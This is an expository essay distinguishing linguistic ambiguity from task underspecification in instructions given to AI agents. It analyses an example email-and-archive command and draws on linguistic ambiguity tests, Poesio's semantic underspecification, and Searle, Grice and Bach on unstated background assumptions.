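# Linguistic ambiguity and task underspecification in instructions to AI systems

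## What an instruction says and what it leaves open

People give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which often doesn't settle what the system should do. One cause is *linguistic ambiguity*, where a sentence has more than one meaning, so careful readers can take it as a request for different things. "Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous because a bank may be a building or the side of a river. The other is *task underspecification*, where the meaning is clear but the sentence still permits results its author would reject. "Book me a flight to Rome" is underspecified because it doesn't include a date.

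Both problems have become more pressing with *agents*. A language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) becomes an agent when it can use tools as well as write. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model reads the request, picks a tool such as a mail program or a database query, fills in the tool's parameters and runs it. The output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user something or gives its final answer. An agent that misunderstands a request may transfer money before the user notices the mistake, whereas a chatbot would produce useless text.

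So imagine an agent with access to a company's mail, its customer database and its staff directory. Someone types:

> Email every manager a report on old accounts with errors, then archive them.

### Twelve readings of one sentence

A *reading* is one complete interpretation of a sentence, with every word sense, grouping, scope and reference fixed. This sentence has at least four places where a reader has to choose.

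The word "accounts" could mean login accounts, which people use to sign in, or customer accounts, which record what clients have bought and owe. This is *lexical ambiguity*, in which a word has more than one sense that fits the sentence. An open linguistics textbook, LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, illustrates it with the headline "Drunk gets nine months in violin case", where "case" could be a container or a legal matter.

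The phrase "with errors" can attach to either of two nouns. If it attaches to "accounts", the report covers only the old accounts that contain errors. If it attaches to "report", the report covers all the old accounts and lists any errors found in them. (Grammar also allows a report that itself contains mistakes, but that is unlikely to be what the user wants.) Linguists use the term *syntactic ambiguity* when the words of a sentence can group in more than one grammatical way. *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (Church and Patil, 1982) uses the command "Put the block in the box on the table" as an example. Either the block goes into a box that is on the table, or the block that is already in the box goes onto the table. According to Church and Patil, some sentences may have hundreds or even thousands of possible groupings.

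"Every manager" and "a report" produce a *scope ambiguity*, in which words such as "every", "a" and "not" can apply in more than one order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives two logical forms for sentences of this shape. For the managers they come out as

$$\forall m\,\exists r\;\mathrm{Sent}(r,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists r\,\forall m\;\mathrm{Sent}(r,m).$$

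In the formula on the left, each manager $m$ receives some report $r$, and different managers may receive different reports. In the formula on the right, a single report goes to all of them. One shared report makes both formulas true, since every manager has then received a report, but it would still disappoint a user who wanted a separate report for each manager.

The last ambiguity is in "them", which could tell the agent to archive the accounts or the reports. This is *referential ambiguity*, which occurs when a pronoun or description could refer to more than one thing. Grammatically, "them" could also refer to the managers or the errors, but archiving a manager makes no sense and archiving an error is odd enough to ignore.

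Four two-way choices give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The choices are not independent, though. If the managers all share one report, then there is only one report, and "them" is plural, so it has to mean the accounts. That rules out four combinations and leaves twelve readings:

| | "them" = the accounts | "them" = the reports |
|---|---|---|
| A report for each manager | 4 readings | 4 readings |
| One shared report | 4 readings | none |

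The 4 in each cell comes from two senses of "accounts" times two places for "with errors".

Confusing some of these readings is nearly harmless, but confusing others is not. On one reading, the agent writes to each manager about faulty customer accounts and then archives the reports. On another, it lists the errors in all old login accounts and then archives all of those accounts, including the ones without errors. The attachment of "with errors" can therefore affect who is able to sign in, as well as what goes in a report.

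Most people would notice at most two or three of the twelve readings, because context rules out the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could mean that the same person is in every accident, though nobody hears it that way. Similarly, people in a billing department take "accounts" to mean customers. A count of readings therefore measures what the grammar and vocabulary allow, but is a poor guide to how often a reader will misunderstand.

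### One reading, many results

Now suppose the user has cleared all this up. The accounts are customer accounts, the report covers only old ones that have errors, each manager gets a separate report, and the accounts go into the archive. One reading remains. Here is some of what the agent still doesn't know:

- What the reports are for. A manager who has to phone the customers needs names and numbers, while a manager who is preparing a budget needs totals. It is also unclear whether each manager wants only their own customers.
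- The cut-off for "old", and whether age runs from the day the account opened or from the last purchase.
- Which data to use, if the billing system and the sales system disagree about what an error is.
- How long the report should be, and whether it should be a spreadsheet or a page of prose.
- What counts as good enough. Can a report go out if the agent could not check three of the accounts?
- Whether somebody has to approve the archiving first.

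*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in instructions into goals, constraints, inputs and context. One of its examples, "List top customers", leaves open whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts approval rules among the constraints on a task.

In the sense that matters here, "old" has a single meaning with no sharp boundary, which makes it an example of *vagueness* and not a fifth ambiguity. The textbook's example is the price of wine: a two-dollar bottle is cheap, a five-hundred-dollar bottle is expensive, and people may reasonably be unsure about a fifty-dollar one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, no investigation can settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. Similarly, the agent can look up the age of an account to the day and still not know whether the account is old.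 The linguist Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats the two phenomena as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation, although people often discuss them together. Vagueness leaves the cut-off open after the reader has chosen a reading, so it belongs with task underspecification and does not add to the count of twelve.

The other gaps arise even when a sentence contains no peculiar word. The Stanford entry on ambiguity gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. His meaning is clear, but the listener still doesn't know which city he is going to. In another of the entry's examples, "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. Expectations depend on the setting, so a diner who gets it raw will be annoyed and a customer at the butcher's will not.

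Two sets make this exact. The *compliance set* of a reading contains all the results that satisfy it. The *acceptable set* contains the results that the user would accept. Write $C(r)$ for the compliance set of reading $r$, and $A$ for the acceptable set. A sentence is linguistically ambiguous when there is more than one candidate for $r$. The task is underspecified when, even with $r$ fixed,

$$C(r) \not\subseteq A,$$

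that is, when some result satisfies the words and the user would reject it anyway. Raw steak at the restaurant is in $C(r)$ and outside $A$. (With a vague word in the sentence, $C(r)$ has a blurred edge, which the notation hides.)

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) give nearly the same definition in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They write $\mathcal{H}$ for the solutions that meet the stated requirements and $\mathcal{H}^*$ for the correct ones, and say the problem arises when $\mathcal{H}$ is a proper superset of $\mathcal{H}^*$. This assumes that every correct solution meets the stated requirements. Real users are often less strict. Someone who wrote "every manager" would probably not mind if the agent skipped a manager who resigned that morning. So it seems better to ask only whether $C(r)$ has members outside $A$, and to let $A$ have a few members outside $C(r)$.

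A large compliance set is not a problem in itself. There are millions of ways to word an email to a manager, and the user would be content with most of them. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, call this "indifferent underspecification", and their example is a request to use any reasonable colour scheme. They contrast it with cases in which the speaker has preferences and relies on the listener to infer them. A boss who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" leaves the choices to the engineer but would still object to many of them. In their framework, a task has explicit constraints, which are stated in the description, and implicit ones, which the user intends but doesn't write down. Every output that satisfies the explicit constraints is in the compliance set, but only those that also satisfy the implicit ones are acceptable.

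Users can also be wrong about what they need. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the *stated requirements* the user wrote, the *inferred requirements* the agent concludes are necessary, and the *true requirements* the task actually has. If the company must keep any account with an open dispute out of the archive, that is a true requirement of the archiving job even if the user has never heard of the rule.

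### Conflicting terms

Researchers use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" inconsistently, partly because people use "ambiguous" loosely in everyday English. For example, they call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, as the Stanford entry on ambiguity notes, although the sentence has one meaning and just doesn't specify which sister.

Some researchers use "ambiguity" broadly, to include underspecification. Kobalczyk and colleagues call the gap between stated requirements and correct solutions both "task ambiguity" and "task underspecification". *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) calls a query ambiguous whenever more than one valid solution fits it. Nearly any request for a piece of writing would be ambiguous by that definition. Pu and colleagues list underspecification, by which they mean missing critical information, as one of "two types of ambiguity".

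Others nest the terms the opposite way, treating ambiguity as a kind of underspecification. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classify as underspecified both a question about "the Giants", who might be a football or a baseball team, and a request for the "best" smartwatches, which gives no standard for "best". On the definitions above, the first is linguistic ambiguity and the second is task underspecification. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applies "semantic underspecification" both to documents that don't cover a situation and to those that describe it in a way that has several incompatible readings. *AM-Bench* does separate ambiguous information from missing information, within a broader category of task underspecification, but one of its ambiguous goals replaces a request for a precise line count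 with a request for a suitable summary. "A suitable summary" has one reading but lacks a standard of suitability.

She and colleagues draw the distinction closest to the one made here. They treat ambiguity as a property of the language and underspecification as a property of the request in its context, so the same request may be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a pending request, and the agent takes this as permission to pay overdue tickets. But they count a request as underspecified whenever the context doesn't single out one interpretation, which includes cases where the context leaves an ambiguous word unresolved.

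From here on, *linguistic ambiguity* means only that a sentence has two or more distinct readings because of its words, structure, scope or references. *Task underspecification* means only that an instruction with one settled reading still permits results the user would reject. Linguists also use the term *semantic underspecification* for meaning that the sentence itself leaves open, which often includes ambiguity. That term always appears in full. When "ambiguity" in a paper refers to missing detail, the paper's findings are evidence about task underspecification.

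### Writing instructions and judging results

Ambiguity and underspecification need different repairs. Rewording can fix ambiguity. "Email each manager a separate report on the customer accounts that are old and have errors, then archive those accounts" settles all four choices and adds only seven words, but it closes none of the gaps in the list above. To close those, the user has to add facts and decisions: a cut-off date, the name of a database, the name of whoever approves archiving. The user may not have some of these to hand, and may not think of others until a bad report arrives.

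An agent can ask for clarification. That is easy in a chat, but much of the interest in agents concerns *long-horizon tasks*, which Pu and colleagues define as work that takes dozens to hundreds of sequential actions, where consulting a person is possible but has drawbacks. They name three: the interruption, the delay while the work waits for an answer, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Not asking has drawbacks too. If the agent guesses a cut-off for "old" at the start, every later step builds on the guess, and the archiving comes at the end, when the managers already have their reports.

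Someone who judges the result has to work out what kind of mistake the agent made. Suppose one agent archives login accounts when the user meant customers. Another archives the right kind of account but treats six months as old, when the user had five years in mind. A judge who checks only whether each result fits some reading of the instruction might pass both agents, and a judge who asks the user would fail both. A better understanding of the user's English might have prevented the first mistake, but it would not have prevented the second, because the number the agent needed was not in the instruction.

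## How linguists tell ambiguity from unspecific meaning

Whether an agent misread its instruction or guessed wrongly at a missing detail depends on how many meanings the instruction had, and first impressions are a poor guide to that. Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, give the example "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State". The sister may be older or younger than the speaker, left-handed or right-handed, new to the job or long settled in it, but the sentence does not have a separate meaning for each possibility. It has one meaning, and linguists call it *general*, or *unspecified*, with respect to those details. "They saw her duck", on the other hand, has two meanings, because "her duck" can refer either to a bird or to her lowering her head.

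For a sentence to be ambiguous, its meaning has to differ between readings, so it isn't enough to show that people can picture it in more than one way.

### What differs between the readings

In a lexical ambiguity, the readings share their grammar and differ in the sense of one word. "Old accounts" picks out one of two collections:

$$\{x : \mathrm{Old}(x)\wedge\mathrm{Login}(x)\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\{x : \mathrm{Old}(x)\wedge\mathrm{Customer}(x)\}.$$

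Readers can usually tell which meaning is intended from what they know about the subject. Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, uses the sentence "Kermit croaked", which can mean that Kermit made a noise like a frog or that he died. Knowing that Kermit is a frog helps a reader choose between the two. Spelling distinguishes "holey" from "holy", which sound alike, and pronunciation distinguishes the noun "refuse" from the verb. Someone typing instructions to an AI agent can rely on spelling but not pronunciation to make such distinctions.

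In a syntactic ambiguity, every word keeps its sense and the grouping changes:

> a report on (old accounts with errors)
>
> (a report on old accounts) with errors

Sometimes added words settle the grouping. "They saw her huge duck" can only be about a bird, and "They saw her duck down into the cellar" is almost certainly about a movement. Where grammar permits both groupings, the reader must rely on knowledge of the things involved. Zwicky and Sadock also repeat Noam Chomsky's argument that two groupings can be truly distinct. "He decided on the boat" means either that he chose the boat or that he made up his mind while aboard, and both patterns can appear in one sentence without redundancy, as in "He decided on the boat on the boat."

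Scope ambiguity is harder to see, because neither the senses nor the grouping need change. Suppose a colleague writes "All these accounts are not safe to delete." The word "not" can apply inside "all" or outside it:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Account}(x)\to\neg\mathrm{Safe}(x))\qquad\text{or}\qquad\neg\forall x\,(\mathrm{Account}(x)\to\mathrm{Safe}(x)).$$

On the left, the agent must not delete any of them, while on the right, at least one is unsafe and the rest may be fine. Poesio notes that writers can fix scope with words such as "each", "the same" and "a different". Sentence structure can also fix it. "A student from every department was at the party" may be about many students, but "A student who was from every department was at the party" is about one student who belongs to every department, because "every" normally can't take scope outside its own clause. By the same rule, "Send me a report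 on every account" may be a request for one report per account, but "Send me a report that covers every account" is a request for a single report.

In a referential ambiguity, the readings differ in what a pronoun or description stands for. "Send every manager his schedule" has these two forms, where $d$ is some man the conversation has already mentioned, say the director:

$$\forall m\,\mathrm{Send}(\mathrm{schedule}(m),m)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\forall m\,\mathrm{Send}(\mathrm{schedule}(d),m).$$

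Readers usually work out what a pronoun refers to from earlier sentences and from how they connect the events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him". "Him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if she was joining in.

Not everyone counts this fourth type as ambiguity. The word "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it, but it has a single meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking". Norvig's *Dimensions of Ambiguity* therefore calls "I'll do it tomorrow" referentially vague but linguistically unambiguous. Poesio groups pronouns with the other ambiguities because a different referent gives a sentence different truth conditions. Poesio's grouping seems more useful for instructions. It is clear to an agent who typed "I", but if "them" could refer to either of two things, the instruction could be either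 of two requests.

### The contradiction test and the identity test

Zwicky and Sadock explain that adding words to make a sentence clearer doesn't show that it was ambiguous. "She wore a sweater" becomes clearer with "white" in front of "sweater", but the original sentence didn't have separate white and coloured meanings. Extra words can either supply a detail that a general sentence left out or select one reading of an ambiguous sentence. A user who clears up an instruction by lengthening it therefore hasn't shown which problem it had.

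Linguists therefore use tests that come out differently in the two cases. In the *contradiction test*, a speaker affirms and denies the same words at once. If the words have two senses, $p$ and $q$, the result can mean

$$p\wedge\neg q,$$

which may well be true. If they have only the sense $p$, the result can only mean $p\wedge\neg p$, which is never true. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward, but someone could truthfully say it of a riverside. "That child isn't a child; she's a girl" is a plain contradiction. The word "child" leaves sex open, and it does so without having a boy sense and a girl sense.

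The result applies only to the difference being tested. "Child" is general about sex but ambiguous between "young person" and "offspring," so a woman with a forty-year-old son can correctly say "My eldest child isn't a child."

The *identity test* relies on phrases such as "and so did Bob", which stand in for words the speaker has left out. The missing words must have the same sense as the words they repeat. "Ann photographed a bank, and so did Bob" can therefore mean that both photographed a building or that both photographed a riverside, but a speaker who means one of each is making a joke. "Ann photographed a child, and so did Bob" is true if both photographed girls, both photographed boys, or one photographed a girl and the other a boy. The child's sex doesn't have to match because it isn't part of the sense of "child".

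Zwicky and Sadock run the test on "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches", which can't mean that Morton wolfed his down while Oliver threw his on the floor. They admit they can't explain why the test works so well, since speakers might in principle have dropped repeated words without regard to sense. The test also works on structural ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that "Han and Chewbacca used superfluous hair removers" has no reading in which Han's device was unnecessary and Chewbacca's removed unnecessary hair.

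The test can classify much of the unclear wording in the company email from the previous section. "Ann archived the accounts, and so did Bob" is misleading if Ann archived logins and Bob archived customer records, so "accounts" is ambiguous. "Ann wrote a report, and so did Bob" is accurate even if Ann produced a spreadsheet and Bob three pages of prose, which shows that "report" just leaves the format unspecified.

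The identity test gives a less clear result for "old". Suppose Ann archived everything over six months old, and Bob everything over five years. "Ann archived the old accounts, and so did Bob" is then a little odd, though less odd than the sentence about the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same mild oddity in "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" when James means tall for a philosopher and Jane means tall for a jockey. Manfred Pinkal, whose theory Poesio builds on, calls an expression ambiguous when people perceive a few distinct alternatives and vague when they perceive a continuous range. By that criterion, "old" is vague, even though the identity test leaves some doubt.

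### Where the tests fail

Both tests work best on words like "bank", whose senses are unrelated. Many words have several related senses, which linguists call *polysemy*. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) discusses its connection with zeugma, the oddity of using one word in two senses at once. The identity test depends on hearing that oddity, which related senses produce only some of the time. A dissertation, for example, is both a set of ideas and a stack of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it sounds odd to call one "thought provoking and yellowed with age", but not "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". Only the linking words differ, so they must be what removes the oddity.

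"Account" is closer to "dissertation" than to "bank". A login account and a customer account are both records in somebody's name, and an online shop may use one record for both. A customer who asks the shop to close "my account" might mean the login, the purchase history or everything. That request may have several senses or one broad sense, and the tests won't reliably show which.

Identity tests are also unreliable when one sense of a word entails the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or, among breeders, a male one. If a speaker saw a male and Harold saw a female, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true whether "dog" has both senses or only the broad one, because both animals are dogs in the broad sense. Any situation that fits a mixture of the senses also fits the broad sense used twice, so the identity test makes the word look general even when it is ambiguous.

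The contradiction test works better here, as long as the speaker affirms the broad sense and denies the narrow one. The reverse would be a contradiction whether or not the word is ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock accept "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" and reject "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness". Their judgment fits the dictionaries, which list a male sense for "dog" but none for "lion".

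The identity test can also indicate ambiguity where there is none. "Grobman is a real genius" may be sincere or sarcastic. Zwicky and Sadock add "and so is Chomsky", choosing somebody for whom sarcasm would be far-fetched, and find that the remark about Grobman now has to be sincere too. By the test, then, "genius" would have a second sense, "idiot". Metaphors would be worse, because there is no limit to the metaphorical uses of a sentence, and each would count as another meaning. Zwicky and Sadock explain that when a speaker has openly stopped being sincere, hearers get no sign of when sincerity resumes, so they assume that it hasn't. As evidence, they point out that the restriction remains even when the speaker repeats the words in full, so that there are no omitted words whose meaning has to match.

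The tests also depend on speakers' judgments, which differ. Linguists have disagreed, for example, about whether "John cut his arm with a knife, and so did Harry" can describe one accident and one deliberate act. George Lakoff thought it could not, Jane-Carol and Jack Catlin thought it could, and Zwicky and Sadock found such mixtures peculiar without ruling them out. It seems sensible to trust the tests on clear cases, and to run several on disputed ones and expect some disagreement.

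### One report for every manager

The scope of "every manager" and "a report" is one of the hard cases, because one reading entails the other. The two formulas from the previous section now need names, $W$ (weak) and $S$ (strong):

$$W:\ \forall m\,\exists r\;\mathrm{Sent}(r,m)\qquad\qquad S:\ \exists r\,\forall m\;\mathrm{Sent}(r,m).$$

The proof that $S$ entails $W$ is short:

1. Suppose $S$ is true. Then some report, call it $r_0$, went to all the managers: $\forall m\,\mathrm{Sent}(r_0,m)$.
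2. Pick any manager $a$. By step 1, $\mathrm{Sent}(r_0,a)$.
3. So there is a report that $a$ received: $\exists r\,\mathrm{Sent}(r,a)$.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which manager $a$ was, so $\forall m\,\exists r\,\mathrm{Sent}(r,m)$, which is $W$.

The reverse doesn't hold. If Ann receives only report 1 and Bob only report 2, $W$ is true and $S$ is false.

This is why one shared report satisfies both readings. Suppose there are three managers and three possible reports, and each manager gets exactly one report. There are $3^3=27$ ways to assign the reports. All 27 satisfy $W$, but only the three in which every manager gets the same report also satisfy $S$.

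Now consider a user who wants each manager to have a different report. Only $3!=6$ of the 27 distributions will do. That user needs a further condition, that no report goes to two managers:

$$\forall r\,\forall m\,\forall m'\,\bigl(\mathrm{Sent}(r,m)\wedge\mathrm{Sent}(r,m')\to m=m'\bigr).$$

Neither $W$ nor $S$ includes it. Choosing a scope helps the user who wants one shared report, because $S$ rules out the other 24 distributions. It doesn't help the user who wants separate reports, because $W$ permits every distribution. That user's problem is task underspecification, even though the sentence also has a scope ambiguity. Adding the word "separate" fixes the problem.

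The identity test can't tell whether $W$ and $S$ are two separate readings, for the same reason as with "dog". Suppose all the managers got one shared report and each engineer got a personal one. "Every manager got a report, and so did every engineer" is true, but it would be true even if both halves meant only $W$. Poesio reports that Ruth Kempson and Annabel Cormack concluded that such sentences have only the weak meaning, $W$, and that hearers work out the strong one, $S$, from context.

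One of Poesio's two reasons for rejecting this as a general account of scope is that the readings don't always line up as weak and strong. "Few students know many languages" can mean that few students know a large number of languages, or that there are many languages that few students know. If every student knows only the same ten languages, the first reading is false and the second is true. If every student knows just one language and every language has plenty of students who know it, the first is true and the second is false. Since each reading can be true without the other, no single weak meaning covers both.

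The other reason is that negation reverses which reading is stronger. Since $S$ entails $W$, $\neg W$ entails $\neg S$, so denying the weak reading is the stronger denial. If sentences always had their weakest reading, "Every manager got a report" would mean $W$ and "It is not the case that every manager got a report" would mean $\neg S$, so the second sentence would not deny the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that avoids the entailment problem: "I'm happy that every man met two women and Jim is too." The sentence can't mean that the speaker is happy about one scope reading and Jim about the other, which suggests a real ambiguity. This is better evidence than the sentence about engineers, because being happy about something doesn't entail being happy about everything that follows from it. For example, a director who would have preferred to send no reports may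 still be glad that everybody got the same one. The case for two readings looks good, though it makes little difference to an agent that has to send a report.

### Several readings in one representation

A program could list the company email's twelve readings, but other sentences have far too many. Poesio's example begins "A politician can fool most voters on most issues" and goes on to deny that any politician can fool all of them all the time. If every order of its quantifiers counted as a separate reading, it would have hundreds of thousands, yet people understand it without effort. Many of the orders are impossible or equivalent to others (both orders of "A student saw a dog" give the same meaning), but too many readings would still remain for a program to list them all before choosing one.

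*Semantic underspecification* began as a way round this. Egg (2009), in *Semantic underspecification*, describes it as a technique for capturing several readings of an ambiguous expression in one representation by deliberately leaving out the differences between them. In Poesio's version, the representation of an ambiguous word stands for the set of its senses:

$$\mathrm{croak}_U=\{\text{make a frog's noise},\ \text{die}\}.$$

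The subscript $U$ means "underspecified". "Kermit croaked" then stands for a set of two claims, one for each sense of "croaked". When a sentence has several ambiguous parts, the number of claims multiplies. If "he" could refer to either of two people, "He croaked" stands for four claims, but the program only has to store one formula.

For scope, Poesio keeps the parsed sentence with "every dog" and "a frog" in their original places. A procedure by the linguist Robin Cooper derives the readings when needed. Each quantified phrase can either take effect where it stands or go into a store and take effect later. In "Every dog saw a frog", applying "a frog" at once gives the reading that each dog saw a frog, not necessarily the same one. Storing "a frog" until after "every dog" gives the reading that all the dogs saw the same frog. For a pronoun, Poesio uses a symbol that stands for the set of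 things it could refer to.

Poesio calls reading such a set as an "or" the *disjunction fallacy*. "The speaker meant $P$, or the speaker meant $Q$" is different from "the speaker meant '$P$ or $Q$'". If ambiguous sentences had "or" meanings, the answer to "Does the butcher have kidneys?" would always be yes, since every butcher has the bodily organs. The difference matters for instructions because a user who types "archive them" means either the accounts or the reports, and has not given permission to archive whichever is more convenient.

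Storing the readings together doesn't explain how a listener picks one. Poesio proposes that listeners apply default rules unless something contradicts them. Under one rule, a listener who hears that a frog "croaked" assumes it made the noise. Under another, a listener who hears that something like a human being "croaked" assumes it died. Kermit the Frog of the Muppets fits both rules, so they lead to conflicting conclusions and the listener notices an ambiguity. Poesio calls this *perceived ambiguity*. It is much rarer than the ambiguity that grammar allows, because a rule applies only when the context meets its conditions.

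A program can use the same approach to decide when to ask for clarification. Poesio worked on a system for planning rail freight by conversation. If a user says "move the engine to Avon" after discussing two engines, the system should ask which one instead of making a plausible guess. An office agent might take "accounts" to mean customer accounts if the sender works in billing, and login accounts if the conversation has been about passwords. If both are true, it has a reason to ask. Poesio assumes, without trying to prove, that people store meanings this way, but a working program was based on the theory.

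### Underspecified but not ambiguous

Poesio uses "underspecified" for sentences whose truth may depend on how the reader fills them in, and calls the sentence about the Ruritanian sister "indeterminate" instead. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) use "underspecified" more widely in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* They treat every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, since further information would settle the reading, but not every underspecified sentence as ambiguous. Their DUST collection pairs underspecified sentences with more specific versions to test whether language models can distinguish the two.

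Egg's classification groups the sentences by whether a sentence's parts mean the same in every reading and whether one grammatical structure fits all the readings.

| | One structure fits all readings | Readings have different structures |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts keep their meaning** | Scope: "Every manager gets a report" | Attachment: "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" |
| **Parts change their meaning** | Related senses, unclear reference, missing information: "Don't spend too much" | Homonyms, which are unrelated words with the same form |

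In the company email, the scope of "every manager" belongs at the top left and the attachment of "with errors" at the top right. The two senses of "accounts" and the two referents of "them" belong at the bottom left. The bottom right cell is the least convincing. As Wildenburg and colleagues point out, "he walked to the bank" has the same structure whichever bank he walked to, so by Egg's questions it belongs on the left. "They saw her duck" fits the bottom right better, because both the meanings of the words and their grouping change.

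Missing information differs from the other categories in the table because a sentence that lacks a detail needn't have a second reading. *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models* (Wildenburg, 2023) explains that Egg's version of the category included only material a hearer can't decode because something went wrong in producing, transmitting or receiving it, as when a bad phone line drops a word. Wildenburg widened the category to include whatever the writer left out, on purpose or not. One of the thesis's examples is "We will meet there", which has a single reading once the reader knows who "we" are and where "there" is.

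Most of the underspecified sentences in DUST are not ambiguous. They make up 1,613 of the 2,123, or about three quarters, by the counts that Wildenburg and colleagues give for each phenomenon. That proportion reflects where they found their material and doesn't represent ordinary English. The 1,613 come from a set of revisions to instructions on the website wikiHow, in which an editor had added something to make a sentence clearer. For example, "Don't spend too much" became "Don't spend too much cash".

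The identity test also indicates that the shorter version is general about the method of payment. "Ann spent too much, and so did Bob" is true if Ann overspent in cash and Bob on a credit card. The longer version is more specific, but to follow it, a reader still has to find out how much counts as too much.

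## Why a fully understood instruction can leave the task open

The editor who changed "Don't spend too much" to "Don't spend too much cash" could also have added an amount, a currency and a deadline. The philosopher John Searle argued, beginning with *Literal meaning* (1978), that something would remain open however many words were added. On his view, the meaning of a sentence settles what would make it true, or what would count as obeying it, only against assumptions that the sentence doesn't contain.

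### Cutting the grass and cutting the cake

Recanati's *The limits of expressibility* (2002) quotes at length an example from Searle's 1980 essay *The Background of Meaning*. Someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to cut the cake who drives a lawnmower over it. Searle holds that "cut" has the same sense in both orders. Listeners know which action to perform because they know what people do with lawns and cakes. "Cut the sand" is just as grammatical, but people have no standard practice of cutting sand, so a listener who hears the order without context doesn't know what to do.

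Another of Searle's examples is a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to the customer's house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. The order mentions none of this, although the customer is speaking literally.

Recanati identifies three features of such assumptions. First, there is no end to them. Second, changing them changes what counts as obeying an instruction. If a firm sold strips of turf for instant lawns, its workers would obey "Cut the grass" by slicing it. Third, stating one assumption brings in others. "Cut the grass with a lawnmower" rules out using a knife, but a gardener could still mow one square metre and stop. "Cut all the grass with a lawnmower" rules that out too, but leaves unstated that the gardener should not mow the neighbour's lawn.

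So someone who writes instructions can make any one assumption explicit, but not all of them at once. Waiters don't need a rule about concrete, because they share the customer's assumptions, but trouble arises when the user takes something for granted and the agent doesn't. Searle's argument shows that an instruction always depends on unstated assumptions, but it would take experiments to find out how often an agent lacks the ones it needs.

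### What a cooperative listener adds

Searle's assumptions are mostly things that no speaker would think to mention, but speakers also leave out things they want the listener to work out. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguishes what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates* by saying it. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker may have implicated, without saying so, that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

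Grice argues that listeners can work this out because they assume the speaker is cooperating, and so is trying to say something true, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. The same expectations apply when people help each other without talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick spoon made of rubber.

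Sending every manager a correctly titled report with nothing useful in it is the office equivalent of handing over the rubber spoon. An agent that reasons as Grice describes would ask what purpose makes the request sensible and discard results that don't serve it. How well this works depends on how well the agent understands the purpose. Grice notes that the purpose of a conversation may be indefinite enough to leave the participants a lot of latitude. A request for a report on old accounts, for example, could sensibly serve several purposes that call for different reports.

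Some sentences don't make a complete claim until the listener adds something. Bach (1994), in *Conversational Impliciture*, gives the example "Steel isn't strong enough". A hearer who knows every word still has to know what the steel isn't strong enough for. Bach calls supplying this *completion*. In *expansion*, the sentence does make a complete claim, but the speaker means a more elaborate one. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, discusses the linguist Robyn Carston's example "There is nothing on television tonight", by which the speaker usually means that nothing interesting is on. Instructions can require both completion and expansion. "Make the report short enough" is incomplete until the agent knows what the report has to be short enough for, and "Email every manager" presumably means every manager in the company.

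Bach distinguishes incompleteness from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has too many meanings, whereas "strong enough" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what something must be strong enough for. One could object that a sentence like "Tipper is ready" makes a complete but very weak claim, that Tipper is ready for something or other. Bach answers that "Tipper isn't ready" should then be able to mean that Tipper isn't ready for anything, and it doesn't seem to have that meaning. This answer is persuasive, and it suggests that an instruction can leave open what to do even when it has fewer than two readings.

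### The defence of literal meaning

The best reply to Searle comes from *minimalists*, who think that every well-formed statement has a complete literal meaning that depends very little on context. The minimalist Emma Borg distinguishes knowing what would make a sentence true from knowing how to check whether it is true. Beyer, in *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions*, quotes Borg on Searle's sentence "John cut the sun". Anyone who knows the words and the grammar knows that this is true if John stands in the cutting relation to the sun. It is false if nothing John does physically affects the sun and true if he severs its mass, though there may be unclear cases in between, as there are for most words. On this view, "Cut the sand" is also meaningful, and a listener puzzled by it understands the English but lacks practical knowledge.

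Cappelen and Lepore, in *A Tall Tale*, use everyday verbs to argue for minimalism. People eat soup and sandwiches, with spoons and with their fingers, in Norway and in New York. The simplest account of "eat" is that it stands for whatever all these activities have in common, and a theory of meaning doesn't have to explain what that is. By the same reasoning, people who mow lawns and people who slice cakes are all cutting, and the differences between these activities are no evidence against "cut" having a single literal meaning.

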